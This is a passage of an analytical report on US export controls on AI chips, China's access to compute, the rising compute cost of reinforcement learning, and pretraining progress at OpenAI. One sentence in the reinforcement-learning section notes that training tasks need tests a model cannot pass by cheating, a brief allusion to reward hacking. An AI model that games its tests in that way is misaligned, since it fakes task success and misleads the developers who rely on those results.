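Here *T* is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip usually does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same at both lengths. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

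Memory speed matters most when a model is serving users, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. Slow memory therefore delays even a fast processor. Nvidia designed the H20 for China around this constraint. The chip had about 15% of the H100's processing speed, which kept it under the US limit at the time, but its memory was faster than the H100's. As a result, it ran large models well but was poorly suited to training them.

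Controls on chipmaking equipment act more slowly than controls on chips and may last longer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. The densest chips require advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and US controls restrict the sale of these machines to China. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese versions of the machines until after 2030.

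### Tightening and loosening since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions of its chips that exchanged data with each other more slowly, to stay within the limits. A year later, BIS stopped those sales with new limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

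| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower limits for chips; licences for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from November | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Government tells Nvidia it will approve H20 sales | Looser |
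| September 2025 | Restrictions extended to companies that blacklisted firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | September rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP, so within nine months the government went from blocking the H20 to considering licences for a far more powerful chip. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the September 2025 rule from 10 November 2025, less than six weeks after the rule was published, until 9 November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, never took effect in practice, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

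### The rules in force in December 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms for selling chips to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter can ask for case-by-case review if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions. Nvidia's newer B200, which has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, does not, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for chips that powerful.

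The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers. For each product, shipments to China cannot exceed half of shipments to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

This more lenient review applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exporting these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, has required a licence since November 2023, and BIS refuses applications by default. Exporters were unsure whether this still applied after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, so on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

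Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid these limits by renting chips from a foreign owner. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Only about 200 to 220 of Nvidia's B300s would reach it, because they are especially fast on 4-bit numbers and so have a high TPP. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, so its cluster was nearly three times the threshold.

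The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres if those data centres had no other Chinese customers. This would be enough to serve users or run small experiments, but it would be a poor way to train a very large model, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results over fast connections. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and using data centres abroad to serve users.

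The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. A data-centre operator therefore has to know how its customers use the chips, and customers could change that use without telling the operator. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

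Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop serving them. BIS will decide each case individually, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences it grants. The rule has strong political support, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But the rule is interim and open for public comment until January, so BIS could still change it.

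### From fewer chips to later models

A developer uses its chips to train new models, run experiments and serve users. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses half of them to serve users. If it loses 30% of its chips but still serves all its users, the number left for training and experiments falls by 60%, from 50,000 to 20,000.

With fewer chips, a developer's training runs take longer or produce smaller models. If it runs fewer experiments, its researchers take longer to find good methods. If it cuts back on serving users instead, it loses revenue that could have paid for more chips.

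Chinese developers have described this shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller compute budget for training. Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of its computing resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These companies have a reason to complain because they want cheaper and better chips, but DeepSeek's admission about V3.2 made its own product look worse.

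Export controls take time to produce such a shortage because they do not remove chips already in use. They mainly slow growth. Suppose the United States has seven times China's compute and increases it by a factor of 2.5 a year, while China manages only 1.5. After one year the ratio is

7 × 2.5 / 1.5 ≈ 11.7

and after two years it is more than 19. In the first months the difference would hardly be noticeable.

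RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. They can't easily stop one company from gathering enough chips for one good model, but they can make it harder for many companies to train models, test ideas and serve hundreds of millions of people at the same time.

### Where Chinese developers get their compute

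Mantell and Stewart report Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Dan Wang gives almost the same ratio, seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These figures are based on where the chips are located, which does not show who uses them. Chinese developers rent many chips in other countries.

Three recent estimates give a rough idea of their main sources. The last column of the table converts each into H100-equivalents.

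| Source of compute | Estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 0.75 to 1.1 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.1 million, if all were H100s |
| Foreign chips rented remotely in 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1 million |

The Huawei estimate comes from Somala and Bye. Its range is wide because Huawei's new Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, while the older Ascend 910C, which combines two processors, is about three-quarters as fast. The estimate for restricted chips comes from SemiAnalysis, via AIAIAI.FYI. The conversion assumes that each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Newer Nvidia chips would provide more compute for the same power. The rental figure comes from the South China Morning Post, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай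 обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

Huawei's figure is one year's production and the other two are stocks, so the three can't be added together. They still show how much Chinese developers depended on American technology. Rented chips alone provided about as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. China also has chips that it bought legally before each tightening of the controls, including H800s and H20s, and they will keep working for years.

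Before BIS issued the November rule, analysts expected the compute that China rents abroad to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If licences are rare under the rule, Chinese developers could lose most of the million they rent now and the further 1.8 million they were expected to add.

Smuggling is harder to measure or stop. The licence requirement for the five countries should make it harder to buy chips there and send them on to China, but its effect depends on enforcement. House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

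### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the power capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, by counting cooling units in satellite images. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that some of the buildings were already in use.

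The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it was selling four months before the building opened. Under that assumption, the three buildings in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have an eighth as much. Colossus 2 alone has about as much compute as all the foreign chips that Chinese companies were renting in 2026.

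Yet Horinger is big enough to train a strong model. If all its chips worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. Huawei's chips might run less efficiently at this scale, but even at half that speed they would perform about 12 times as much. This supports RAND's point that controls can constrain an industry without preventing individual models. But Horinger serves many users, so no single developer is likely to have all of it for three months.

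### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

Supporters can point to a large compute gap that will probably persist. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes a quarter as many chips and each does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Huawei plans to stack processors to get around SMIC's limits, but its AI chips won't use the technique until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to use it in 2028.

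Export controls may not explain all of China's compute gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage partly to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even with free access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer than their American competitors, so the controls account only for the chips they could have afforded but were unable to buy.

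The critics' best evidence is that Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind in November 2026, more than four years after the first chip controls, and the lag of major open-weight models at release has shown no clear upward trend since 2024. A simple estimate suggests that it should have been longer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sevenfold shortage should put a developer behind by

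ln 7 / ln 10 ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to this, and Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Most other measurements are shorter.

Part of the explanation may be that national totals are misleading. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the important measure is the compute in a single project. By its estimate, OpenAI had only 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put half of its 10% share into one national project, that project would have about 5%, matching the lower estimate for OpenAI. No export rule would prevent this, but the other Chinese developers would have to share the remaining half.

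Supporters also say that distillation, rented chips and late enforcement have hidden the effect of the controls. RAND criticised US officials in 2025 for taking months, despite warnings, to restrict chips well suited to running models. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, predicts that if Washington tightens the controls and disrupts distillation, the United States and its allies could have a commanding lead by 2028, and that otherwise China could be close to the frontier.

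Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, doubts that distillation hides a large lag in Chinese AI. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and notes that Moonshot developed its own method for making many agents work together. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. If he is right, better engineering has partly made up for the shortage of chips, and new restrictions on distillation won't reveal a large lag.

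The masking argument also has a logical weakness, because its supporters can count a long lag as proof that the controls work and a short one as proof that something is hiding their effect. It can be tested only when whatever supposedly hides the effect disappears. This began to happen in autumn 2026, when restrictions on distillation, rented chips and smuggling all became stricter. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) depicts the American lead growing as a result, from between three and six months to nine months. If open-weight models are still only two or three months behind in late 2027, despite few licences and little smuggling, the critics' case will be much stronger than the supporters'.

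The restrictions arrived together, so a longer lag alone would not show which one caused it. If losing rented chips caused the lag, developers that relied heavily on chips rented abroad should fall further behind than those that mostly used chips in China, whether or not they had copied Claude.

Critics also argue that the controls encourage China to build its own supply. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. Hart also says that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licences are available. Each American restriction gives Huawei more guaranteed customers, who then write software for its chips,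 and this makes it harder for them to switch back to American ones.

These plans look smaller in H100-equivalents. At half an H100 each, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, its 2030 target equals about 10 million H100s. Nvidia will make about 6 million chips in 2026 alone, which would equal 15 million H100s at 2.5 H100s per chip. The controls have probably strengthened Huawei's position in China, but Huawei is still growing too slowly to replace what Chinese developers could have bought or rented without the controls.

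Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* questions the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its lead through chips and cloud services. The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether it can. Equipment controls may keep Huawei years behind until 2030, but if China then makes its own advanced lithography machines, the United States will have lost its strongest means of restricting supply and most of its Chinese market.

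### Which figures to watch

Changes in the legal text are the easiest signal to observe but the least reliable guide to supply. The H20 ban lasted about three months, and BIS suspended the September 2025 rule within six weeks. The new H200 policy clearly loosened the formal rules, but it adds little compute if Chinese companies do not want the chips. The November 2026 rule could be a near-total ban or a minor inconvenience, depending on the licences granted.

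Chip deliveries are a better guide, and they give useful early warning. Cottier and Bye put the time between a chip's sale and its operation at four months, and a training run takes about three, so a fall in deliveries should affect new models roughly seven months later. But smuggled chips go unreported, and chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia are never delivered to China.

The best measure is the amount of working compute that Chinese developers can use, wherever it is. It includes Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and rentals, and leaves out chips in warehouses or unfinished buildings. It gives about three months' warning, which is less than deliveries give. The estimates are also rough. The top of Horinger's range is almost four times the bottom, so only large changes would be visible.

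Cancelled rentals may be the first sign of such a change. SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If all of it was chip rental at $2 per H100 per hour, that money would have rented about 720,000 H100s for one year, or 240,000 for three. The clearest evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when existing providers will need licences. If BIS refuses most of them, replacing the million rented H100-equivalents would take about a year of Huawei's entire production.

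## The growing compute cost of reinforcement learning

A chip shortage does more harm if training a competitive model takes more compute each year, and reinforcement learning (RL) has increased the compute needed. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, RL added only a little to the compute used for pretraining. Six months later, xAI appeared to be using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Yet other developers have come close to the leaders' benchmark scores with a fraction of their compute. How much RL's compute requirements slow diffusion therefore depends on how much of the leaders' work others can reuse.

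### Why long tasks cost so much

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RL, it has to write whole solutions, usually several for each problem, and often learns only at the end whether they worked. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model tried 48 mathematics problems 16 times each at every training step. Each attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long, so a single step could require about 11 million tokens of output.

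The training method then compares attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, attempt *i* earns the credit

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

where *r*ᵢ is its score and *r̄* is the average score of all 16 attempts. Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. If all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so most of the computation spent on that problem is wasted.

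Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model less information per token as tasks get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn per token from RL and from pretraining. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. A token of pretraining text offers up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. For tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, so RL would provide roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

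Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Graders can give partial credit, which carries more information than a simple pass or fail. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment.

Developers also have to build the training tasks. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warns that hard problems suitable for RL are limited in number and may be difficult to find, write or generate. A mathematics problem needs only a known answer, but a programming task needs working software and tests that the model can't pass by cheating.

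### From R1 to Grok 4

DeepSeek used about 100,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through RL alone. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper, put this training run at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At a typical cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $200,000.

Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is much higher, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 20% of pretraining and would cost $1 million. R1-Zero's 100,000 H800 hours could not have provided that much computation, because each chip would have had to run at 1.7 times its top speed for 16-bit numbers. At a more realistic 30% of top speed, the chips would have performed about 10²³ FLOP, or 3% to 4% of pretraining. DeepSeek's own figure is therefore more believable for R1-Zero, though R1 went through further training.

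| Model | RL compute as a share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10%, including other post-training | DeepSeek's technical report |
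| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100% | Ord's reading of a chart from xAI's launch video |

While RL's share was small, developers could increase it cheaply. If RL uses *r* times as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*)

A tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by 9% if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. The total is multiplied by 1.8 if RL starts at 10%, and by 5.5 if RL already equals pretraining. The tenfold increase in RL between OpenAI's o1 and o3 therefore probably added little to the total training cost, but the same increase after Grok 4 would have been extremely expensive.

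Ord believes that GPT-5 used roughly ten times as much RL compute as o3. In October 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were approaching the point that xAI had reached. The data on training that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 measure only pretraining, so they don't show whether the two companies have passed that point. They do show how much RL can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from RL.

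### How quickly the returns diminish

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, to estimate the returns to additional compute. Letting a model use 100 times more compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement through training took about 10,000 times more RL compute. He estimates that a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is impossible for a company whose RL already costs as much as its pretraining.

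Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates depend on a few points from OpenAI charts with unnumbered axes. Better algorithms can also change the returns to compute. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their ScaleRL method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the advantage may not hold at OpenAI's scale.

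Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly measured how many of them the model could solve. The share solved, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the RL compute used so far, *R*₀ the starting score and *A* the ceiling the score approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* at 2, a model achieves 90% of its possible gain at three times *C*ₘ and 99% at ten times.

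In the longest training run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000. Different methods had different performance ceilings, and a method that did well in a small test could lose to another in a large one. In one early version of the method, calculating the model's final outputs more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer that doesn't know about such a fix couldn't make up the difference by using more compute.

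The more recent *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve flattens toward its ceiling only with far more compute than most training runs use. Before that, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. This simpler rule reliably predicted mathematics scores with up to twice the compute, but was less consistent for coding and planning. Neither study shows what a further thousandfold increase would bring.

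The shape of the curve affects how easily followers can catch up. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's RL compute, and both budgets grow by the same factor. If each doubling adds the same number of points, the follower stays the same number of points behind. If the curve flattens toward a ceiling, the gap almost disappears as both approach it. With *B* at 2, a follower at *C*ₘ has half of the possible gain, compared with 99% for the leader. After both increase their compute tenfold, the follower has 99% and the leader has 99.99%. The leader can regain an advantage by moving to harder tasks, where both are far from the ceiling.

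Followers may also benefit when the leaders can no longer increase RL compute so quickly. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that RL compute, then growing tenfold every few months, would soon grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

Developers that reach a score later have so far needed much less compute than the developer that reached it first. Epoch AI gives the following scores and estimates of total training compute for six models.

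| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

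Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 173 days after GPT-5. It scored 1.8 points lower and used about 11.4 times less compute. If better methods alone explained the saving, their efficiency would have had to improve each year by a factor of

11.4^(365/173) ≈ 170

No measured rate of efficiency improvement comes close to that. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

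The next table shows how much of the saving different rates would explain. Gundlach and colleagues attributed the 3.2-fold rate to algorithms in their study of prices, and the tenfold rate is a generous assumption.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain in 173 days | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.35 | 8.4 |
| 3.2-fold | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Patel and Han's rate may be too low for large models. Their biggest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 used over half a million times as much. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods save little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection, the larger source of their gains, matters less for big models. Their rate also leaves out the invention of reasoning models, because they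 measured only pretraining. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute.

Errors in the compute estimates could explain a large part of the rest. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and its totals for each model don't separate RL from pretraining. If GPT-5 used a third as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the required improvement falls from 170-fold a year to about 17-fold.

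The 1.8-point difference in scores also matters, because it represents about 46 days of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year. Adding those days to the 173 days reduces the required rate from 170-fold to about 58-fold a year. Kimi K2.5's score may also overstate its general ability if Moonshot tuned it to public benchmarks more heavily than OpenAI tuned GPT-5.

OpenAI may have used some of its compute for things the index doesn't measure. Patel and Han note that frontier developers train their models on up to 100 times more data than would minimize training cost. This lets them use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run during RL and when serving customers.

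Moonshot could also learn from earlier models, including by training on their outputs. Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a follower several-fold would cover much of what remains. For example, a saving of 3 from distillation, a gain of 1.35 from better methods and an overestimate of GPT-5's compute by a factor of 2.8 would together explain the whole difference:

3 × 1.35 × 2.8 ≈ 11.3

Other combinations work equally well, so the calculation can't show how much Moonshot copied.

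Comparing Grok 4 with DeepSeek-V3.2 shows that such ratios are a poor measure of efficiency. V3.2 came out 145 days later, scored one point lower and used about 120 times less compute. If better methods alone explained the difference, efficiency would have had to improve more than 160,000-fold a year. More likely, Grok 4 was inefficient for its score, since GPT-5 scored higher with an estimated eighth of the compute. The first developer to try RL on such a scale spends compute on mistakes that later developers can avoid.

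### What followers can reuse

Comparing the Chinese models in the table with each other avoids the uncertain figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the best score among the Chinese models rose by 6 points, or about 9 points a year, while training compute grew by less than 50%. Chinese developers therefore improved at almost two-thirds of the frontier's pace without a large increase in compute. Some of that progress may have come from distillation, which became harder in autumn 2026.

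A developer can use little RL compute if it builds on other developers' models. To make Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and fine-tuned its version on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The RL stage then took only about 10²³ FLOP, and the model's benchmark scores were comparable with those of R1 and o1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed even less RL after learning from o3-mini's outputs. Epoch AI cautions that these small RL stages are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier, because both models first learned from a stronger one.

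Published research spares followers from running the experiments themselves. Khatri and colleagues' whole study used four times as much compute as its longest run, and anyone can now use their recipe and their code for fitting the curves. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same process across the industry, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out and reproduce its main advances.

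The leading developers' newest training methods are mostly private, and some may help only developers with a lot of compute. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% in one of 10²⁵. A follower that tests such a method in small runs may see too little benefit to adopt it. Epoch AI adds that experiments to find good tasks and scoring methods could take far more compute than the final training run. A developer with few chips would have to choose between those experiments and the final run.

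A strong base model also reduces the compute that RL needs. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. Followers can benefit if someone publishes a strong base model, but leaders with better private base models benefit more.

Anthropic's progress suggests that money and chips are not enough to exploit RL quickly. In a late comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The author suspects that the benefits of large-scale RL reached Anthropic about a year later. Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to its use of coding agents in its own research. If the delay did come from RL, one of the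 best-funded companies took longer to get RL's full benefits than DeepSeek took to match o1, so know-how may be as scarce as compute.

RL's gains also seem concentrated in the skills that developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on several measures around the time developers began using more RL. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This fits Ord's prediction that RL would produce deep skill in some areas without the broad improvement that came from larger pretraining runs. A follower can therefore compete by focusing its RL on a few valuable skills, such as coding, while remaining weaker elsewhere.

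Evidence up to early 2026 suggested that the compute needed for RL had not excluded followers. If that changes, open-weight models should fall further behind mainly on long tasks, where each attempt uses the most compute. Hiding reasoning traces would produce the same pattern among developers that copy closed models. Rising compute requirements would also affect developers that don't copy but have little compute, so comparing the two groups would help to separate the causes.

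### Faster progress in pretraining

Leaders may also be pulling ahead in pretraining, which many people thought had stalled. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of how well its base models predict text. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is calculated from the probability a model gives to each correct token and averaged over all tokens. A lower loss is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76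 to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the losses of 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the newer rate.

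The acceleration may be partly a recovery from earlier failures. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reads the chart as showing little pretraining progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has applied its backlog of research, and competitors that didn't have this problem have less to catch up on.

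Measurement problems could also exaggerate the change. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI says its test sample is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that version, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

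Better methods can spread through hiring and rediscovery, but a follower can't copy a larger training run without the chips. Distillation is also a poor substitute for pretraining as a source of broad knowledge, which was V3.2's weak point.

An agreement among the leading companies could narrow the gap instead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shared the company's loss curve and described Pachocki's proposal. Companies would adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If followers did not join, they could catch up while the leaders waited. But Kaplan notes that loss does not account for RL. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies held back in pretraining would push RL harder or use the time to find better training methods,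 so the leaders could still extend their advantage.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, nine months after OpenAI's loss began to drop faster, and open-weight models had not fallen further behind by then. A larger pretraining lead might not show up in the measured lag yet, because OpenAI's chart also includes a stronger internal model that it had not released.

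## Government limits on releasing or exporting model weights

A government could slow diffusion by law even if developers had enough compute and wanted to publish their weights. US officials have considered many such limits since January 2025, but none has stopped a developer from publishing a model. The strictest limit they enforced covered two closed models from Anthropic and lasted 18 days.

### Four kinds of limit

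Governments can restrict a model at different points on its way to users.

| Kind of limit | Whom it binds | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|
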